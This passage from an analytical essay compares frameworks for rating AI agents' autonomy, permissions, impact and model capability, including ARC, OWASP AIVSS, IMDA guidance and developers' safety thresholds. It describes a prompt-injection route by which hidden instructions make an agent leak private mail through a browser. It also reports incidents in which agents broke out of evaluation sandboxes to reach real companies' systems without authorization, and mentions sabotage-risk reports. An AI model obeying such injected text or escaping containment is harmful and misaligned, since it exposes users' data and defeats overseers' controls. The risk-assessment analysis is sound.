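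Three researchers used the method on ten AutoGen applications and agreed on final scores. Eight applications were at the higher level for actions, and seven were at that level for environment. Seven never consulted the user. On observability, five were at the lower level and five at the middle. (The paper's text says that no system received a lower score on observability, but its table of results shows those five.)

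Cihon and colleagues report the attributes separately, and their results show that adding them up would hide differences between applications. If the three levels are scored 1, 2 and 3, the applications Composio and AutoTx both total 11. Composio gets the maximum of 6 for impact, because it can run arbitrary code outside a protective container, and 5 out of 9 for lack of oversight. AutoTx gets 4 for impact, because it uses pre-configured tools inside a container, and 7 for lack of oversight.

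The impact half was also harder to score reliably. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human in the loop, but only 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to judge because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. Environment was hard to judge because an agent in a restricted setting may still reach other systems by sending them requests.

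Some problems would remain even if raters agreed perfectly. The human-input setting may show that a user is in the loop even though that user talks to only one agent, which directs many others that consult nobody. Raters also cannot tell from the code how an agent's actions will change its surroundings over time, or how it will behave in situations its developers did not expect.

A Docker container shields the computer that hosts the agent, but by default the agent can still use the internet, so it could empty a bank account if it had the password. The container therefore protects less than its place in the impact half might suggest. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that use in critical settings affects impact, but orchestration code often won't show where a company will use an agent or how much money the agent will handle.

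### Impact as an entry requirement

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) treats impact as a minimum requirement for being an agent. A system must be able to alter its environment in a meaningful, persistent and measurable way. It must also pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the state of its environment. Basic chatbots and classification systems do not meet these requirements.

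Systems that pass then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. On environmental interaction, a robotic arm that picks up parts from set locations is at the threshold level. A delivery robot that changes its route around obstacles is intermediate, and a household robot that chooses the right utensils for each recipe is advanced.

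These levels reflect sophistication, even though the minimum requirement is about causing change. Bent rates the "Smallville" agents, simulated characters in a virtual town, as intermediate to advanced for environmental interaction, but rates a personal assistant that makes travel plans and phone calls as only intermediate. Yet the assistant can leave someone with the wrong flight, while the characters can only affect a sandbox. Once a system has qualified as an agent, this dimension gives an assessor little help in judging possible harm.

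### Keeping autonomy apart from impact

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent can be highly autonomous even if it can change little. Their scale of user roles, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5, measures only how far an agent is designed to work without its user. They describe an agent that has high autonomy but low agency because its only tool is a calculator, which it uses to process large volumes of calculations continuously in the background, unsupervised. Another agent, which has many tools but deliberately asks for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

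They exclude impact from autonomy but include part of it in agency, which for them includes the capacity to carry out an intended action. Chan and colleagues also use "agency" for something broader than autonomy, so the two papers differ less than their terms suggest. The clearer conflict is with Cihon and colleagues, who would give the calculator agent a lower autonomy score because it can do so little.

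Feng and colleagues also consider stakes when they discuss which level suits which job. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4, where the user only approves actions or resolves problems, for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. At level 5 the user has no control except an emergency off switch. They think such agents may be justified in a closed environment that keeps consequences from reaching the outside world. A developer who follows this advice has to assess impact before choosing a level of autonomy.

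Their proposed autonomy certificates work similarly. A certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as model, prompts and tools) and its environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. An outside body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a tool that could alter a database, or after moving it to a new environment.

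A certificate would therefore record facts that affect an agent's impact but would not grade that impact. A level 4 certificate would not guarantee that a human approves the agent's actions, because the framework allows the user to be another AI agent.

The test Feng and colleagues propose has a weakness too, because the level it assigns depends partly on the agent's competence. They suggest running an agent without help and placing it at level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, testers increase the user's involvement until it succeeds. An unreliable agent could therefore score below level 5 because it needs help, even though its owner leaves it running with no supervision.

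### Payments and photographs

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers up to $2 million at a time, and an accountant must approve each payment. A family's agent sorts holiday photographs into albums every night, and nobody checks its work. On scales from 1 to 3, the payments agent might get 3 for impact and 1 for freedom from oversight, while the photo agent might get 1 for impact and 3 for freedom from oversight. The two agents then have the same combined score, whether the scores are added (4) or multiplied (3).

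The tie hides how much the company depends on the accountant. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions quickly have less chance to consider each one. If the accountant starts approving payments without reading them, the payments agent's scores become 3 and 3, the highest possible. The photo agent's position can't get worse in this way because it already has no oversight.

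There is still a good argument for combining impact with oversight at some point, because an unsupervised agent causes harm only if nobody stops it and it can change something important. Multiplying the two scores captures this if an agent that can change nothing gets 0 for impact, since its total is then 0 however little supervision it has. But a regulator who has the separate scores can multiply them when needed, and could not recover them from the product alone.

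Most of these researchers show their components, so losing detail in a single total is only a small objection to their work. What they count as impact is a bigger problem. Suppose the payments agent uses one pre-configured tool inside a Docker container, and the photo agent runs its own code directly on the family's computer. On Cihon and colleagues' attributes, the payments agent would get the middle level for actions and environment, and the lower level for human in the loop. The photo agent would get the higher level for all three.

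This ranking makes some sense because an agent that can run any code on the family's computer could delete files or send emails instead of sorting pictures. But an assessor who relied on it would supervise the photo agent more closely without learning that the other agent handles $2 million payments. Ranking by directness of impact would also put the photo agent first, since it acts on the albums without a human in between. Under Feng and colleagues' levels, the payments agent would be at level 4 and the photo agent at level 5, which correctly describes their supervision but doesn't account for the money involved.

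## The case for rating permissions and tools

An organization can look up much of what its agent may do, because the configuration lists the tools the agent can call, the systems in which it can change data as well as read it, and its spending limits. No file records the agent's overall capacity for impact, so an assessor can only estimate it. The main argument for rating permissions instead is that an organization can check them, and can change them if the rating is too high.

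For example, an auditor can read the payments agent's $2 million limit in its settings. The harm to the company from a mistaken payment depends on its cash reserves and on whether the recipient returns the money. The company can lower the limit without knowing either.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions make possible. The action-space grows when an agent moves from a sandbox to a company's internal systems and then to outside services, or when it can write data as well as read it. IMDA advises organizations to give an agent only the access its task requires, and to rely on access controls more than on prompts. Access controls can block a tool even when the agent ignores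 a prompt that tells it not to use that tool, as it may do.

Permissions don't always show what an agent can do, though. IMDA points out that a "computer use" agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser, so its list of tools might have only one entry. Permissions can also be hard to interpret, which is why Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed least about actions.

### Capability as an upper limit

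A company that rates permissions still has to decide which ones to grant. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they developed for this at ExxonMobil. They give each system an autonomous capability level, which describes what it can do regardless of company policy, and an allowed autonomy level, which describes how much the company lets it do.

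| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Makes recommendations, and people do everything else |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
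| 5 | Runs an entire operation, monitors it and adapts | Acts under policies set in advance, with no human intervention |

Reviewers start with capability, which sets an upper limit on permission, so a C4 system can receive A4 at most. They then weigh the potential impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. A system may therefore receive less permission than its capability allows. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a workplace, where an employee may be fully able to do a job and still need approval first.

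Two ExxonMobil systems illustrate the procedure. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that receives live readings from drilling sensors. It is a C4 system because it can break the request "find and fix data gaps" into steps and assign them to specialized agents. The company runs it at A3, since an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. The company could also move it down to A2, where people would make the repairs, without reassessing its capability.

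The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It has capability C3 but only gives advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against outside data, and a company can't undo a poor choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

These decisions depend mostly on reversibility and possible harm, which the two sets of levels don't grade. Zheng and colleagues leave that assessment to the company's existing risk questionnaires, which the paper does not reproduce. The allowed autonomy levels also combine supervision with reach, because their scope grows from a single task at A1 to the whole organization at A5. The agent that sorts family photographs is hard to place on them because it has no supervision but a very small scope. A higher level also doesn't always permit more action, since an A1 agent can carry out a small task while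 an A2 agent can only recommend.

Both examples come from the company that designed the framework. Zheng and colleagues say reviewers should reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave testing this to future work.

### From twelve grades to one tier

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, grade permissions and possible harm directly. An assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

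- *Autonomy:* how closely people supervise the agent.
- *Decision scope:* how much of the organization its decisions affect.
- *Temporal coupling:* whether its errors can build on one another over time.
- *Action authority:* what kinds of action it can perform.
- *System reach:* which systems it can access.
- *Blast radius:* how widely a failure could cause harm.
- *Persistence:* how much it remembers.
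- *Reversibility:* whether people can undo its actions.
- *Control authority:* whether it directs other agents.
- *Data sensitivity:* how confidential its data is.
- *Aggregation risk:* what harm could come from accumulating information.
- *Data egress paths:* how data can leave the system.

Three of the dimensions are especially close to efficacy.

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
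|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Creates or modifies content | Has full authority to execute transactions |
| Decision scope | Local decisions for one task | Decisions for a domain or business function | Decisions for the whole enterprise |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |

An assessor can read an agent's action authority, system reach and persistence from its configuration. Rating blast radius and reversibility takes more judgement. A setting may show that an agent can write to a database, but not how many patients' treatment depends on that database. So even a rubric based largely on permissions needs some of the estimates its supporters hoped to avoid.

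The twelve grades then determine which of three tiers an agent is in. It is in Tier 3 if it gets a 3 on any dimension or if its user is only an observer, which is the user's role at the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. It is in Tier 2 if its highest grade is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every grade is 1 and the average is below 1.5. Intermediate autonomy can also move a borderline case from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

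Liu and colleagues say that averaging the grades helps separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one grade above 1, which already puts the agent in a higher tier, so an agent's tier is in effect its highest grade.

There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of grades. One leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the other 527,345, over 99%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly over these sets, but Liu and colleagues also put four of their seven example types of agent in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. They defend the strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a good reason not to average the grades, but if most of a company's agents end up in Tier 3, the company can't use the tier to decide which of them to examine first.

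One of the examples also conflicts with the rubric. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute financial actions such as payments and algorithmic trades, yet grade their action authority as 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. This helps put the transaction agent in Tier 2, below a decision support system that gets a 3 for handling regulated data. The rubric's wording implies a 3 for the transaction agent's action authority, which would move it to Tier 3.

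Liu and colleagues say these scores are illustrative and reflect typical deployments, not specific systems. They admit that users may interpret the dimensions differently, but report no test of how often independent raters agree. All three authors are affiliated with the Responsible AI Institute, which offers ARC as an interactive tool and so has an interest in its adoption.

### Impact and likelihood

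ARC puts any unsupervised agent in Tier 3, so Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent would be in the same tier as a surgical robot. Singapore's framework avoids this by separating the factors that affect how bad a failure would be from those that affect how likely it is.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. The original version summarized risk as depending on factors such as the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy, as IMDA put it. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, lists five factors for impact:

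- how much error the domain and use case can tolerate
- whether the agent can access sensitive data
- whether it can access external systems
- whether it can write as well as read, and how many kinds of action it can take
- whether people can easily reverse its actions.

Five factors also affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its access to external systems, whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, and the complexity of the whole system. IMDA added the last two in version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies. External access is on both lists. An agent that sends data to an outside service could leak the data or overload the service, which makes failures worse, and one that reads web pages could encounter malicious instructions, which makes failures more likely.

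IMDA's impact factors cover much of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean by efficacy, and IMDA lists autonomy under likelihood, which fits their case for keeping autonomy and efficacy separate. If the payments agent stops asking the accountant for approval, a wrong payment becomes more likely, but the largest possible payment is still $2 million. IMDA does not assign numbers to the factors or explain how to combine them, so two organizations could use the same lists and reach different conclusions.

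IMDA includes a case study of how Dayos, which sells business automation software, turned such factors into decisions in its system for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

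Dayos rates each action instead of giving the agent a single rating, so one agent can have wide freedom for some jobs and none for others. This is more precise, but it still depends on good judgement about each action. For example, Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible and audits a sample of automated actions every two weeks. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, nobody can recall the files the impostor copied in the meantime.

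### Scoring flaws in agents

Security specialists usually rate individual flaws in a system rather than the system as a whole. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has adapted this practice to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The calculation starts with a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an established standard for rating software flaws. An assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language to control actions, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The factors increase the severity as follows:

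uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers have a working method and is 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, malware sends false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 2.3 and the final score is 9.2. In another example, an attacker uses an agent to impersonate someone and extort money from a chief executive, and the final score is 9.3.

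OWASP would treat these two scores as equivalent, because both are in its "critical" band and differences within a band have no practical meaning. The scores also reflect how easy an attack is, and the attack on the water plant requires privileged access. Even so, an assessor would learn little from 9.2 and 9.3 about how much each agent could change.

OWASP also warns users not to average the scores of different flaws, because the scores are ordinal. Adding the ten factors has the same problem as adding ranks in the efficacy matrix.

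### An email assistant and a payments agent

Suppose a company has an assistant that reads an employee's mailbox and drafts replies in it but cannot send them. The company also has a payments agent that can pay invoices of up to $10,000 without the accountant's approval. It receives invoices as structured data and can pay only suppliers on a fixed list, and finance staff can stop it at any time. Both agents handle confidential data and keep some memory during a session.

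On ARC's rubric, reasonable grades would be:

| Dimension | Email assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 |
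| Data egress paths | 1 | 1 |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** |

Some of these grades are debatable. Drafting an email could count as creating content, which would give the assistant a 2 for action authority but leave it in Tier 2. The payments agent is in Tier 3 because it can execute transactions and reach an outside bank.

This ranking seems right, but it depends on how sensitive the assistant's data is. If the employee worked at a hospital and the mailbox contained patients' records, the assistant would get a 3 for data sensitivity and join the payments agent in Tier 3, even though it could still only write drafts. ARC's tiers therefore mix the harm an agent could do by changing things with the harm it could do by exposing information it can access. The separate grades for action authority, blast radius and reversibility describe efficacy better than the tier does.

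The two agents score almost the same on OWASP's ten factors. Both get 0.5 for tools, because each can read and write within tight limits. They also match on context, opacity and memory (0.5 each) and on identity, other agents and self-modification (0 each). The payments agent scores higher on autonomy (1 against 0), but the assistant scores higher on natural language (1 against 0), because the employee's typed requests directly control it. The assistant might also score higher on unpredictability (1 against 0.5), which would bring the totals to 4.0 for the assistant and 3.5 for the payments agent.

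The difference in consequences has to come from the CVSS score. Suppose both agents have a flaw that lets an outsider insert false instructions, and that it scores 4.0 in the assistant and 8.0 in the payments agent. The final scores are 6.3 (medium) and 8.7 (high). OWASP's method then ranks the agents in the same order as ARC, but it can't score an agent without a known flaw. ARC would be more useful to a company that wants to compare agents before anyone has found one.

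### Permissions in combination

The main objection to rating permissions is that they can combine into effects that no single permission reveals. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted outside content, and can communicate with external services. An attacker can hide instructions in the outside content that cause the agent to send the private data out.

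The email assistant already meets two of these conditions, because it reads private mail and some of that mail comes from strangers. Suppose an engineer gives it a browser to look up opening hours. Even if the browser can only load pages, a stranger could send an email telling the assistant to load a web address that contains text from the mailbox, and whoever runs the website would receive that text. ARC would move the assistant to Tier 3 because the browser reaches third-party systems. It would do the same for an assistant with a browser and no private mail, so the tier wouldn't show that the problem came from combining the browser with private mail and messages from strangers.

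Supporters of permission ratings can reply that organizations can rate combinations too. A company could use software to flag every agent that meets all three conditions, then remove one of the conditions. IMDA recommends a broader method called taint tracing, in which engineers map an agent's workflows and follow where untrusted data could go. IMDA's factor for system complexity also covers risks that arise when other factors combine.

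The reply works only if assessors look at the whole system. Zheng and colleagues do this when they rate the data repair system C4, although they rate each specialized agent inside it only C3. Liu and colleagues instead give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so three Tier 2 agents remain in Tier 2 as a group even if one reads private files, another reads outside messages and the third can send data out.

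Checking combinations also requires knowing which ones are dangerous. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 sets of three. Software can search them all for the lethal trifecta, but not for a pattern that nobody has described.

A company can't inspect the permissions of other organizations' agents either. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between different organizations' agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address, and that populations of agents may acquire abilities that no individual agent has. One partial remedy is to limit contact between agents. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD by default confines each software vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform. MSD then has fewer combinations to assess, but it gives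 up some tasks that require those agents to work across platforms.

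## The case for assessing model capability first

A rating of an agent's permissions describes one deployment, which may soon change. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety testing, to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Anyone who had rated the products available at launch had new ones to rate within four weeks, but the tests of what Astra itself could do were still relevant.

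Another reason to start with the model is that many products can use the same one. If 5,000 products use one model and a careful assessment of each takes two days, assessing them all would take 10,000 working days, and every new tool or permission would add to the work. The developer can test the model once and retrain it if the results are worrying, whereas a company that only rents access can't retrain it.

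Some decisions also come before there is a product to rate. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The model had no customers yet, so nobody could have looked up what they allowed it to do. But OpenAI already had to decide how to secure the computers it was using to train and test Astra.

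Finally, a capable system may gain access that nobody granted it. A list of permissions limits an agent only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces the list. The same list is therefore stronger evidence of safety for a weak model than for one that can find unknown flaws in software.

### Capability in principle and in context

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2024) distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities from its contextual capabilities. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, in its current environment, with the affordances it has. The recommending trader and the executing trader have the same absolute capabilities because they share a model, but only the executing trader has the contextual capability to buy shares.

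They also define reachable capabilities as what a system can do now plus what it could do after using its present affordances to gain more. For example, an office assistant may have no access to the payment system but be able to email the finance department. If it could persuade someone there to give it an account, making payments would be a reachable capability, though not yet a contextual one.

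The three sets are nested:

contextual capabilities ⊆ reachable capabilities ⊆ absolute capabilities

A permission rating is meant to describe the smallest set, and a test of the model is meant to describe the largest. The middle set matters most for an agent that is already running, and it is the hardest to assess. It depends on both the model's skill and its access, so neither the rating nor the test is enough to determine it.

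The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also treats the two separately. It lists capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances as sources of systemic risk. It counts access to tools as an affordance, and groups affordances with other features of a release, such as the level of human oversight and the number of users. A developer who follows the chapter therefore has to consider more than capability, including the number of users, which the efficacy matrix omits. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks under the Code.

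### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Several AI developers have adopted safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

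Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of risk with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The reference to tools means that even a capability threshold assumes some affordances, though these are the ones somebody could provide rather than the ones a particular product has.

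OpenAI's evaluators therefore use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run and alter the model), the evaluators may also need to train the model further, as an attacker could. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as one of the elements that developers' policies share.

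OpenAI grades only the model, and considers deployment, including what the agent can reach, at the next stage, when choosing safeguards. It may limit access to people it trusts, or restrict the model's permissions so that the model can't carry out a harmful action. It also reassesses an existing model after a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature, if the earlier reports no longer apply.

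Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with a similar structure. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Anthropic (2026) now publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, which moves the policy some way beyond testing one model at a time. The policy still has capability thresholds, including one for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI research and development. The second applies to AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers could take the original wording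 to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling productivity could speed up progress by much less than that, for example if researchers still had to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

It isn't always clear whether a model has reached a threshold, either. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that being confident of this was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. The need for such judgement somewhat weakens the case for preferring capability ratings because they look more objective than estimates of impact.

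### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a designation it had given no earlier model. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of developing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests on a well-protected browser and operating system, Astra also found previously unknown flaws and worked out how to exploit them.

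OpenAI's published benchmark results are for Astra with the access given to approved cybersecurity defenders under the Daybreak Blue programme, not for the default product. In jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate helped OpenAI argue that it could release the model safely, but it did not lower the rating.

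Access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions began with a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model itself would go first to a limited set of organizations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use for unauthorized actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API stops.

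Astra's capability triggered these measures, but OpenAI then adjusted them to the user and the product. A separate efficacy score would describe that adjustment. A tester with the advanced cyber functions can do things with Astra that a ChatGPT subscriber can't, although both use a model with the same Critical rating.

Astra also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which set a threshold for action but did not say which safeguards would be enough. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI still described a revision as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, it had paused some training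 for two weeks and tightened its controls.

According to the same post, the revision is meant to reflect models' capabilities "and the environments in which they operate". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it judges whether its protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". Both statements bring OpenAI's position closer to that of people who grade efficacy, although neither includes a scale for it.

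### When a simulated environment is not sealed

In 2026, agents in evaluations that were supposed to be isolated reached real outside systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models accessed real companies' systems without authorization.

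These incidents matter for the efficacy matrix because agents in simulated environments get its lowest scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define such environments as having controlled boundaries, so an assessor who chooses that column assumes that the boundary will hold. If the boundary fails, the score was wrong from the start. An agent with constrained control scores E.1 in a simulated environment but E.3 in a physical one, the matrix's closest category for another company's computers.

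Even a small chance of escape can matter a great deal. Suppose each level of the matrix represents ten times as much impact as the one below, which is the assumption that best justifies adding its ranks. An E.1 agent then has an impact of 10 and an E.3 agent an impact of 1,000. If the first has a 1% chance of escaping and becoming the second, its expected impact is:

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9

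The small chance of escape roughly doubles the expected impact. At a 10% chance, the expected impact is 109, slightly more than the 100 of an agent at E.2. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an assessor should sometimes spend more time on the boundary than on what the agent does inside it.

The likelihood of an escape depends partly on the model. AlphaGo can only choose moves in a board game, so it is safe to assume that its effects will stay inside the simulation. That assumption is much weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, even in an identical sandbox. Yet the matrix gives two agents the same score if they have the same control over the same simulation, however much their other skills differ. This is the best argument for testing the model before scoring efficacy, because the assessor needs the test result to know which column of the matrix to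 use.

An assessor could deal with this by recording two levels, one if the boundary holds and one if it fails, along with the evidence that it holds against that particular model. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, saying that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### An upper bound on efficacy

People who score efficacy separately can accept all of this and still think a capability rating is not enough. Capability sets an upper bound on what a deployment can do, but the deployment may fall far short of it because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, an agentic profile also depends on environment and tools.

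OpenAI's own ratings illustrate the problem, because two models with the same rating differ in who can use them and what those people can make them do. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. Astra has the same rating and is available to ordinary paying customers.

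The upper bound can be written as a formula. Let E(m, a) be the efficacy of model m with a set of affordances a. Then:

U(m) = the highest value of E(m, a) for any possible a

By definition, no deployment of the model can exceed U(m). But nobody can test every possible set of affordances, so the highest value that testers find may be below U(m). OpenAI describes any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use. Someone may later build a better scaffold than the testers had. The testers may also miss techniques that were already available. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ones, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A product could therefore do more than the model's capability rating suggests, so developers need to leave a margin or test again.

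The bound is also of little use for assessing harms that take no skill. A poor model could open the gates of a dam by mistake if an engineer had connected it to the controls. U(m) is high for almost any model that can call a tool, because somebody could connect it to something dangerous. Capability thresholds work better when skill is the main obstacle to harm, as in finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are almost no help in judging whether a company's payments agent might send $2 million to the wrong supplier. That mistake takes one bad decision, and the loss would be far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

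Starting with capability therefore makes sense for a developer deciding how to train, test and release a powerful model. The company running the payments agent learns more from the spending limit and from whether it could recover the money. It needs the capability result mainly to judge whether the agent could get around that limit.

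## Measuring control over outcomes: empowerment

The levels of causal impact in the efficacy matrix depend on words such as "minor" and "substantial", which two assessors could easily read differently. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest instead quantifying an agent's control by its empowerment, which is how much the agent's actions can affect what it later observes.

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure as a general-purpose goal for adaptive systems, to replace goals that engineers design for each task. They observed that sugar helps a bacterium, and money helps a person, partly by giving them more options. Simply counting the available actions would be an inaccurate measure of these options, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory can deal with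 both problems.

### From actions to observations

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one thing helps to determine another. Suppose someone sees only what an agent observes after acting, and has to work out what the agent did. If the agent chose among four equally likely actions and each leads to a different observation, the observation identifies the action. It provides 2 bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If all four actions lead to the same observation, it provides 0 bits.

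For an action A and a later observation O, the formula is:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) × p(o | a) × log₂ [p(o | a) ÷ p(o)]

The sum covers every pair of an action a and an observation o. Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(o | a) is the probability of observing o after a, and p(o) is the overall probability of o.

Mutual information therefore depends on the agent's habits. If an agent always takes the same action, its observations reveal nothing about its choice, because there was nothing to work out. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any set of probabilities p(a) could produce. Engineers use it to describe how much a telephone line can carry, regardless of what people say on it. Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a line of this kind that runs from an agent's actions to its own sensors:

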